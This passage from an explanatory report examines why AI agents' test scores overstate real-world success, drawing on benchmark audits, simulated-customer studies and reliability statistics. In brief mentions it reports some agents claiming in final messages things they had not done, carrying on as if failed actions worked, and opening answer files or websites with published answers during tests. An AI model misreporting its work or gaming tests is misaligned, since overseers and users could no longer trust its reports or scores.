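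In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company was hiring people again because its approach had led to "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). He denied that this was a retreat from AI and described it as a change of priorities, according to *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* (Mousicos, 2025). But the financial forecast had nearly come true. Klarna's filing for a stock-market listing reported savings of more than $39 million in the past year and said the assistant did work equivalent to that of 800 staff, according to American Banker's *Klarna files for long-awaited U.S. IPO*. The forecast was for profit, which is not quite the same as savings, and both figures come from Klarna. The company had also made its forecast after seeing a month of live results, which developers don't have before launch.

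Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a clearer mistake about how many staff it needed. ITPro reported that in July 2025 the bank announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Weeks later the bank reversed the decision and told Information Age that it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant. The staff union said that calls had been rising, and The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reported that the bank had to concede this. The increase in calls doesn't show how often the bot failed, since calls can rise for unrelated reasons.

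Salesforce, a business-software company, sells Agentforce, which customers use to run their own agents. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, had said that the company's agents were about 93% accurate. The Information later reported that Salesforce executives' trust in language models had declined, but the company disputed this account. In *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Morgan reports that a Salesforce executive said the company was combining language models with fixed rules because even 90% consistency was not good enough in finance or healthcare. Salesforce changed its approach, but without a later accuracy figure, we can't conclude that the 93% figure was wrong.

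Cases like these can't show how often companies are too optimistic, because journalists are much more likely to report a reversal than a launch that went as planned. Suppose 100 companies launch customer-service agents and 10 of them do far worse than forecast. If the press reports eight of those 10 but only nine of the other 90, bad shortfalls will make up 47% of the published cases but only 10% of the launches. Companies that cut jobs because of a new agent were also probably more confident in it than most, so their results could fall further short of their forecasts. Some failures go unreported because companies quietly drop projects, but nobody knows how many.

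A survey of all projects, successful or not, avoids part of this problem. Fortune cites an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return. That suggests widespread optimism about returns, though a project that narrowly missed its target counts the same as one that lost everything. A disappointing return can also come from high costs or low demand, even if the software works as well as its developers expected.

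### The missing study

No published dataset appears to compare the failure rates developers predicted for their agents before launch with the rates that followed. OpenAI has checked the accuracy of its pre-release predictions, but it based them on rehearsals of deployment rather than on its engineers' expectations. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that coding agents overestimate their own success, but this doesn't show whether their developers do too.

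A simple study would settle whether developers overestimate their agents. Before launch, each team would write down which requests its forecast covers, what counts as a failure, the agent's test score and the success rate it expects. Individual engineers would also make private forecasts, with a reward for accuracy. After launch, reviewers who had not seen the forecasts would grade a random sample of the agent's real tasks, and the researchers would average the forecast errors across all launches.

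The number of launches would matter more than the number of tasks graded per agent. Suppose forecast errors typically vary by eight percentage points between launches, and reviewers grade 400 tasks for each agent. If an agent succeeds 85% of the time, the random choice of tasks adds an error of about 1.8 points, which raises the total variation only to √(8² + 1.8²) = 8.2 points. Sixty launches would then be enough to estimate the average error to within about two points and detect a bias of three or four points. Studying 240 launches would halve that margin, while grading 4,000 tasks per agent would barely reduce it.

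Researchers would have to enrol teams before anyone knew how well their agents would perform, and keep every team in the results. If a company cancelled a launch, researchers could still run the agent on real requests without letting its actions take effect. They would also need to grade the version the team made its forecast about, since developers often fix an agent in its first weeks. A forecast can also change the outcome, because a team that expects many failures may add human checks that prevent them. Reviewers could allow for this by recording what the agent did before anyone corrected it. If researchers also had the test scores, they could see how much teams already lower their expectations to allow for the difference between tests and real use.

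## How much worse do agents perform outside the test?

A company could use its own logs to measure the gap between its agent's performance in tests and in deployment, but few appear to have published the results. Most public evidence comes from researchers who took an existing test and changed one part of it, such as who judges the work or who plays the customer. Agents usually do worse after such a change, sometimes much worse. But some tests also mark correct work as wrong, and people who work alongside an agent can get more out of it than its test score would suggest.

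### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a public test of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent reads a description of each problem and changes the project's code to fix it. Automated tests that the agent can't see then check the fix. In a working project, the change would also have to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the code.

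In March 2026 METR reported how often maintainers would accept changes that agents had written for these problems. It had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 changes to 95 problems by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. They didn't know which changes came from AI. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave their main reason.

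The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so some of their rejections reflect differences in taste between maintainers. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose a model passes the automated tests on 58% of problems and maintainers accept its changes on 23%, which are about the averages in METR's results. The raw gap is 35 points. Dividing 23% by 0.68 raises the acceptance rate to 34% and reduces the gap to 24 points. Across the five models, the average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it.

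METR's margin of error for the adjusted figure leaves out the uncertainty that comes from having only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate for such changes could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap in the example between about 15 and 29 points.

The maintainers rejected some changes for untidy code or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke something else or didn't fix the problem. A company that only needs working code might count the untidy changes as successes, but METR found a similar gap when it counted every change that a maintainer considered at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

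METR told the maintainers not to penalise agents for failing to write tests, which projects normally require, so maintainers might accept less of the agents' code in practice. But each agent had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually get comments and revise their code. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. Still, a developer would be too optimistic if they read the 58% test score as the share of problems an agent will solve to a maintainer's satisfaction at the first attempt.

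METR's data don't establish whether the gap is growing. Across all five models, it seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but when METR included only the models that led the field when they were released, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Real customers and simulated ones

The refund team would face a different problem, because its agent has to talk to people. Tests of customer-service agents usually have a language model play the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave that role to 451 people instead. They used all 165 retail and airline tasks in τ-bench and tested the same agent, running on GPT-5.2, with both human and simulated customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, and succeeded 77.8%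 of the time with the most favourable one.

The simulated customers were easier to serve. They tended to give all the relevant details at once, while people gave them piecemeal. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulated customers were more likely to suggest another approach. But agents succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users or write like people than they did with real people. Zhou and colleagues put this down to the models' trouble following the task instructions.

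The 14-point gap comes from the simulated customer that made the agent look best, so the typical gap was smaller. The participants were paid to act out a written scenario and had no money at stake. A real customer with a missing refund might be less prepared than they were, or more determined to correct the agent's mistakes.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller average gap, but it varied with who the customers were. The researchers ran τ-bench's retail tasks five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent never completed to tasks it always completed. Simulated success on these 18 tasks averaged 50% by design. When participants in the United States played the customer, the agent's success rate was 45.2%.

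The success rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English, about the same as for the simulated customers. It was 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues allowed for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 people in this age group spoke African American Vernacular English. A team that tests with simulated customers could estimate the success rate correctly for one group of customers and overestimate it by 11 points for another.

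The simulation also gave misleading results about which tasks were hard. On tasks the agent had never completed with a simulated customer, it succeeded with people 31% of the time. Some of that is luck, since a task with a true success rate of 30% still has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row. But on tasks with 60% simulated success, the agent succeeded with people only 39% of the time, and luck is a poor explanation for that drop. The simulated average across all the retail tasks was about 68%, so if only chance were involved, repeating the 60% tasks should have produced a success rate slightly above 60%.

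Even the choice of model that simulates the customer can change an agent's score by several points. The GPT-4o agent completed 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. If the refund team's 94% came from simulated conversations, the same agent might have scored noticeably higher or lower with a different model playing the customer.

### Harder tasks and untidy data

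By early 2025, the developers of two web-browsing agents, Browser Use and OpenAI's Operator, had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a test that runs on live websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested these and four other agents on 300 tasks across 136 websites, with at least two people grading each attempt. Operator completed 61% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56%. The other four, including Browser Use, completed between 28% and 31%.

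Much of the drop came from the choice of tasks. WebVoyager covers 15 websites, and many of its tasks need little more than a search. Xue and colleagues built a crude agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but 22% of a sample of the new ones. WebVoyager's automatic grader also agreed with human graders only 71% to 77% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o. The grader often passed failed attempts because it relied on the agent's final message, which could describe things the agent hadn't done.

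The new test also differs from real use. Xue and colleagues left out ambiguous requests and sites with strong bot protection, both of which ordinary users run into, but they also told the agents not to use Google, which most users would allow. Operator's success rate with the public could therefore have been higher or lower than 61%. It would also have depended on the tasks, since Operator completed 83% of those that took a person five steps or fewer. These agents are long out of date, so the study is better evidence of how much scores can change with the tasks than of how well web agents work now.

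Realistic data can make an agent fail even when the request is simple. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a simulated shop selling computer parts, on tasks written by people with customer support experience. One customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled "VortexLabs". Several models searched for the name with the space, found nothing and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. A stronger model treated the empty result as odd and searched another way. GPT-5.2, the best of the models in December 2025, still failed about 40% of the 150 tasks. That figure is also a test score, not a failure rate in deployment, but the Vortex Labs example shows the kind of mistake that a test with tidy data would miss.

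### Reworded requests and broken tools

In Princeton's reliability study, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the same tasks under different conditions. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors and GAIA's 165 assistant tasks, which involve browsing the web and handling files. They ran every task five times and tried five rewordings of each instruction. In separate runs, they gave tools a 20% chance of failing and changed the names and formats of the data that tools returned.

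Rewording requests reduced agents' accuracy more than tool failures did. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public page with the study's results, reports that 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed. When requests were reworded, agents kept between 76% and 96%. The most accurate agent completed 80% of tasks and kept 90% of that accuracy under rewording, so it would complete roughly 72% of reworded requests. On this evidence, the refund team should worry more about how customers phrase their requests than about an occasional timeout in the order database, though the study tested only a sample of the faults that can occur in a live system.

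The four dimensions of reliability improved unevenly over the two years of model releases:

- **Safety** improved clearly. Recent models broke the rules of their task much less often, and serious violations were rare.
- **Predictability** improved in part. Agents are better calibrated, but on GAIA they have become no better at telling which particular tasks they will fail.
- **Robustness** was already high for tool failures and format changes, and the latest models are modestly better at coping with rewording.
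- **Consistency** improved little. Agents that can do a task often fail it on another attempt, and small models are frequently as consistent as large ones or more so.

Consistency here means getting the same result each time, so an agent that always fails a task is perfectly consistent on it. One that succeeds on four attempts out of five scores only 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single run is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent would complete the same task again, and an agent may be much less likely to succeed repeatedly than once.

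The tracker's latest update added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability rose much less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. A developer who assumes that a higher-scoring new model will also be more reliable would be too optimistic, at least for models up to mid-2026.

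### Tests that fail correct work

A test can also make an agent look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. An agent that fixed the bug but gave its function another name would fail.

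The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that could solve everything from the descriptions alone might still score only around 84%. But OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning used knowledge of a later version of the software. Flawed problems can therefore also raise the score of an agent that remembers the answers.

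This audit is compatible with METR's maintainer study, even though METR's reviewers looked at 31 of the AI changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid work on only one problem. OpenAI checked whether a test could fail a correct solution, while METR checked whether the agent's actual solution was good enough, and an agent can still give a bad solution when the test is unfair. METR also recalculated its gap to allow for wrongly failed work and got similar results, so faulty tests are unlikely to account for the 24 points.

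OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Leading models' scores had nevertheless risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete work passes. We therefore can't assume that fixing a faulty benchmark would raise an agent's score.

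The Princeton team found errors in its own test software that could raise or lower agents' scores. Agents working on GAIA could open a file containing the correct answers, and some went to websites that had published them. A missing piece of software also made agents fail every task that involved a spreadsheet in a common format. The team fixed both problems before publishing its final results.

In customer service, the automatic grade often differs from the customer's judgment. A conversation passes τ-bench if the database ends up in the expected state. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. At a pass rate of 63.6%, about 26 of every 100 conversations failed although the customer considered them successful, and about 21 passed although the customer didn't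 consider them fully successful. These differences nearly cancel, so the success rate as judged by customers would be about 68%, close to the official score, even though the grade and the customer's judgment differ on almost half of the conversations.

The agent may have given some of the satisfied customers something that company policy forbids, and others a good result that the grader didn't expect, as with Opus 4.5's flight booking. A team would have to read a sample of the disputed conversations to find out how often each happens.

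### Users who choose and correct

In deployment, people choose which tasks to give an agent and can step in when the work goes wrong, whereas in a test the developer sets the tasks and the agent works alone. Anthropic (2026) measured success in real use by having Claude judge a sample of its own conversations from November 2025. Claude rated 67% of conversations on the public chat site as successful, but 49% of requests through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. Anthropic suggests that chat users do better because they can clarify what they want and ask for corrections. The API data also include only one request and one reply at a time, so a task that succeeded on the next exchange could count as a failure.

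Anthropic then compared these results with a measure from METR's tests: how long a task would take a person when the model succeeds at it half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR's figure was two hours. In Anthropic's API data, success fell to 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours. In the chat data, success fell so slowly that Anthropic had to extend the trend line to estimate that it would reach 50% at about 19 hours.

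These figures don't show that Claude was better in use than in METR's test. METR gave it a fixed set of software tasks, while users brought tasks they expected it to handle. Claude itself estimated how long each of the users' tasks would take a person. If people stop asking for tasks that usually fail, the success rate rises without any change in the model. The rate can also fall when a better model comes out, because people start asking for harder tasks.

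Some evidence suggests that users' skill matters too. In data from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same kind of task, and 4 points after also controlling for country, model and purpose. Users may improve with practice, but those who got poor results early on may also have stopped using Claude and dropped out of the data.

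How much users steer varies widely between products. According to Anthropic (2026), the median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, had a single instruction from the user. Still, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and left Claude most of the decisions about how to do it.

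The refund agent would benefit less from this kind of help. A customer can correct a wrong order number but can't check whether the agent has applied the shop's policy properly, and customers don't limit themselves to requests the agent handles well. The company could, however, send only routine requests to the agent and the rest to its staff. The agent passed 97.8% of routine cases in testing, so if it did equally well on real ones, its success rate in the field would be higher than its overall test score of 94%.

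### The size of the gaps

The refund team can't add these gaps together and subtract the total from 94%. The same failure could appear in two of the studies, because customers who phrase requests oddly may also be the ones simulated customers represent badly. The agents studied also had different starting scores. An agent that passes 94% of its cases might lose fewer points than one that passes 60%, or more if its test was unusually easy. Researchers probably look hardest at tests they already distrust, which would make the published gaps larger than typical ones.

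| Study | Date | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | March 2026 | Automated tests and maintainers' decisions on AI-written code | 24 points lower with maintainers (35 before adjustment) |
| Zhou and colleagues | March 2026 | The same agent with simulated customers and with people | Up to 14 points lower with people |
| Seshadri and colleagues | January 2026 | Simulated customers and US participants on 18 retail tasks | 5 points lower on average, with no drop for one dialect group and 11 points for another |
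| Xue and colleagues | April 2025 | Developers' reported scores and a harder test with human graders | About 30 points lower for Operator and 60 for Browser Use |
| Princeton | 2026 | Original and reworded instructions | Agents lost 4% to 24% of their accuracy |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified's tests and engineers' review of 138 often-failed problems | 59% of the problems flawed, so scores can be too low, though leaked answers raise them |
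| OpenAI | After February 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro's tests and engineers' review | About 30% of tasks broken, with errors in both directions |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | Length of task with 50% success in METR's test and in real use | 2 hours in the test, 3.5 hours through the API and about 19 hours in chat (extrapolated) |

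## Why can a test score be too high when nobody is biased?

Lenient graders and unusually cooperative simulated customers explain some of the gaps between tests and real use. But a score can be too high even when the grading is perfect and the team doesn't want to flatter its agent. This can happen when real tasks have more steps than test tasks, users need the agent to succeed every time, the team picks the best of several versions, real requests are harder than the test cases, or serious failures are too rare to show up in a test.

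### Tasks with many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. It completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes about 82% of 20-step tasks and 61% of 50-step tasks. People tend to overestimate the chance that every step succeeds, but even a team that calculates it correctly will expect too much if its test tasks are shorter than real ones. If the refund agent's 94% came from ten-step cases and real requests take 20 steps, the formula gives a success rate of 0.94², or about 88%, on real requests.

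An agent that corrects its mistakes does better than this. If it fixes a share r of its errors, its success rate is (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ. At 99% per step, fixing half the errors raises success on 20-step tasks from 82% to 90%. But many agents recover badly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. In 80% of failures, averaged across 14 models, the agent had not recovered from a tool error, an unsuccessful lookup or an unmet precondition, and sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. The researchers classified each failure by its most visible symptom, so the tool error was not necessarily the cause. Still, a test in which tools and lookups rarely fail would reveal little about how well an agent recovers.

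Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's data on task length, which METR measures by how long a task takes a person. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a person. Its success rate on a task of t minutes is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The agent reaches 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% only on tasks about a seventieth as long, which is less than a minute if the half-life is an hour.

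The model roughly fitted METR's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes and reached 80% success on 15-minute tasks, a quarter of the half-life, whereas the model predicts a third. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that across AI models, the task length for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the length for 50%. METR had too few tasks to estimate the length for success rates as high as 95%.

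In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting new evidence from a Weibull curve. This curve has an extra parameter, k. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. Estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, an agent reaches 99% success only on tasks about 1/1,200 as long as its half-life, compared with 1/70 if the hazard is constant. But METR's curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull and gave a task length for 99% success about 20 times as long, so Ord called these lengths "deeply uncertain".

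*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) showed that METR's success curves cannot establish that the hazard falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 100 minutes. The agent then completes 71.7% of 10-minute tasks and 56.0% of 20-minute tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, a 71.7% success rate at 10 minutes would imply 51.3% at 20 minutes. The hazard therefore appears to fall, even though it is constant within each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

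Zhao also tested whether the same steps become harder for a model when the task is longer. Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple calculations, each using the previous result. It got 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when they were the first half of a 48-step task. With a second model and chains twice as long, the difference was 32 percentage points. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate fell to that of a short task.

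These were arithmetic puzzles rather than agent tasks, but they show that p can fall as n rises. A team that measured p on short tasks would then overestimate success on long ones, even with the right formula. The team would do better to test tasks of realistic length, or to split long jobs into stages and check each result.

### The same task, every time

An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts on average might succeed five times out of five on anywhere from 59% to 90% of tasks. If it has a 90% chance of success on every task, it completes all five attempts on 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of them. If it always completes nine tasks out of ten and never completes the tenth, the figure is 90%. In general, the chance of succeeding k times out of k, written pass^k, is the average of pᵢᵏ across tasks, where pᵢ is the agent's success rate on task i. Rabanser and colleagues point out that average accuracy alone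 doesn't distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random.

To estimate pass^k, a team has to run each task at least k times. If an agent solves a task c times in m runs, the estimated chance that k attempts all succeed is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all m runs. For eight successes in ten runs and k = 5, that is 56/252, or 22%. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs of each problem for every agent and setting. Li and colleagues ran each of their business tasks 20 times.

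| Agent | Attempts | Average success | Success on every attempt | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, coding | 5 | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, coding | 5 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, business tasks | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3, business tasks | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | Under 0.01% |

All four agents were far more consistent than if every task were equally hard, so their failures were concentrated in some tasks. Zhao cites a similar finding in METR's data, where runs of the same task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, against about 60% expected if runs were independent. But the agents differed a lot. Claude Opus 5 beat Kimi-K3 by nine points on average and by 30 points on completing a task in all 20 runs.

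The average is still the right forecast of the share of requests an agent will handle, provided the requests resemble the test cases. It is too high only as a forecast of the chance that the agent will keep succeeding at a task someone needs done every day. Most of the refund agent's customers will ask once, so the team can use the average, but knowing which requests fail would also help. If the failures are concentrated in a few kinds of request, the company can send those to its staff. If they are spread evenly, a second attempt would usually work, as long as something detects that the first one failed.

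Reruns can also inflate a score. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing each case, and the team reruns the failed cases to rule out technical glitches. If the team counts a pass on either attempt, the expected score is 99%. In the study by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B completed 51.7% of tasks on an average attempt, 89.4% at least once in 20 attempts, and 10.9% on all 20. Counting the best attempt at each task would therefore have made the model look much more reliable than it was.

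Luck affects ordinary scores as well. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the full test ten times with each agent and setting, and the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even when they set the models to always choose the most likely next word, which in theory removes the randomness. A team comparing two versions of its agent could easily mistake a difference of this size for an improvement.

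### Picking the best version

Suppose a team builds 20 versions of an agent, each with a true success rate of 80%, and tests each on its own random set of 100 cases. The standard error of a score, the typical size of the error due to luck, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The best version should score about 80 + 1.87 × 4 = 87.5%, although it will succeed only 80% of the time after launch.

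Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed how it disappoints people who choose the option with the highest estimated value. In one of their examples, quoted on the wiki page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the person who chooses that option should expect to get 0.85 less than estimated. The average rises slowly with the number of options, to 1.03 for four and 1.77 for 16.

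In practice, some versions are better than others. Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points around 80%, and the standard error is still 4 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, and the best one averages 89.3%. Only 3²/5² = 36% of its lead over the average is real, so its expected true rate is 83.4%. Choosing it gains the team 3.4 points over an average version, but taking its score at face value would overestimate its true rate by about 6 points. Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for this with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". Here, that means keeping only 36% of the lead.

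Most teams test every version on the same cases, which reduces the problem, because a difficult set lowers all the scores together and a shared error can't help one version win. If the correlation between versions' errors is ρ, the expected excess in the original example is 1.87 × 4 × √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, it falls from 7.5 points to 3.7. But if the 100 cases happen to be easy, all 20 scores will still be too high, and comparing them won't reveal it.

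A team can also run into the optimizer's curse by repeatedly changing one agent's instructions, rerunning the same test, and keeping each change that raises the score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, automated this process by having AI models rewrite their own instructions. They compared the final score on the reused test set with accuracy on 600 unseen items. The score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test items, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. In the runs where they checked every proposal, only 4% to 39% of the changes proposed after the first rewrite were real improvements, so many harmful changes could be accepted because of a lucky score.

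The remedy is to score the chosen version once on a fresh set of cases. In the original example, its expected score on those cases is 80%. A small fresh set removes the bias, but the score is still noisy. When Hu and Tang measured a loop's improvement on 64 unused items, the estimates were right on average, but individual ones were off by about 6 points. If the team dislikes the fresh result, picks another version and scores it on the same cases, it has started selecting again.

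Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, get more out of a limited supply of fresh cases by splitting them many times. In each split, they use one part to decide how much weight each shortlisted version gets and the other part to score the result. The average score over the splits estimates how well the whole procedure of choosing a version works on new cases, rather than how well one lucky winner did.

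### A different mix of requests

An agent's overall success rate is the sum of its success rates on different kinds of request, each multiplied by that kind's share of the total. The refund agent passed 97.8% of routine cases and 60% of hard ones, and hard cases made up 10% of the test:

0.9 × 97.8% + 0.1 × 60% = 94%

If hard cases make up 40% of real requests, the same agent succeeds less often:

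0.6 × 97.8% + 0.4 × 60% = 83%

The agent is no worse at either kind of request, and each test case may have been fair. Each ten-point increase in the share of hard requests lowers the success rate by 3.8 points. If only 5% of real requests were hard, the agent would succeed 96% of the time, and the test score would instead be too low. Developers may not know the true shares before launch, especially if the company's simplest requests already go through an online form and never reach the agent.

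Success can vary even more between types of business. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69% of retail tasks and 8% of car-insurance tasks. Claude Opus 5 did much better but still ranged from 81% on retail to 50% on travel bookings. GPT-5.4 had almost the same overall average as Opus 5 (65% against 67%) but ranged only from 55% to 76%, so a change in the mix of businesses would affect it less. A company that tested Opus 5 on retail tasks and then also used it for travel bookings would get a lower success rate than it had measured in testing.

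Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warned that test results predict reliability only if the test cases statistically represent the inputs a program will get in use. They noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another.

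The refund team can reweight its results if it learns the real share of hard requests, but the answer will be rough because the team tested only 20 hard cases. Its 12 passes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 36% to 81%. If 40% of real requests are hard, that range alone puts the overall success rate between 73% and 91%. Testing 100 hard cases instead of 20 would cut the standard error on their success rate from 11 percentage points to 5. Reweighting also assumes that the test's hard cases are as hard as the real ones, which a team can't check from the test itself.

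### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose none of the refund agent's 12 failures in testing sent money to the wrong account. The observed rate of that failure is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no such failure in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 200 cases the bound is 1.5%. If the company handles 10,000 refunds a month, the test doesn't rule out 150 of them going to the wrong account.

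A failure that happens once in 500 requests would have a 67% chance of not appearing in a 200-case test. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 cases with no wrong payments. If there were one wrong payment in n cases, the upper bound on the rate would rise to about 4.7/n, and the team would need about 47,000 cases. Running the same 200 cases 150 times each wouldn't be a substitute, because it would never reveal a fault triggered only by an unusual request that isn't among them.

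Littlewood and Strigini examined much stricter requirements, such as the rule that critical systems in airliners should have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They assumed a program had run for a time t₀ without failing and that the observer had no other information about its reliability. The probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is then t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance it will fail within the next 1,000. To have an even chance of surviving another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

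Debugging doesn't solve this problem. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later repairs take more testing and bring smaller gains. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. Between those points, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so earlier runs without failures are weaker evidence about the repaired program. The same is true of earlier runs when a team changes an agent's instructions or switches it to a new model.

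Some complex software has proved extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for that reliability came from using many copies over a long time, and no developer has such evidence before launch. Littlewood and Strigini argue that evidence from earlier products helps only a little, because developers rarely have many close precedents. If a development method has succeeded in all ten attempts and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds is 11/12, or about 92%, which is far too low for an aircraft.

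Few agents need to be as safe as an airliner, and a company can run thousands of simulated requests in parallel overnight. If those requests resemble real ones, the company can in principle test for a target such as one wrong payment in 10,000. It can also limit the damage from errors without measuring their rate so precisely. For example, ordinary code outside the agent could block any refund to an account that did not make the original payment.

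### What a larger test would fix

Suppose a team runs ten times as many test cases but builds them the same way as before. This reduces errors caused by luck, but not errors caused by differences between the test cases and real requests.

| Why the score misleads | Effect of ten times as many cases | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Real tasks have more steps | None | Testing tasks of realistic length |
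| Users need success every time | None, if each case runs only once | Running each case several times |
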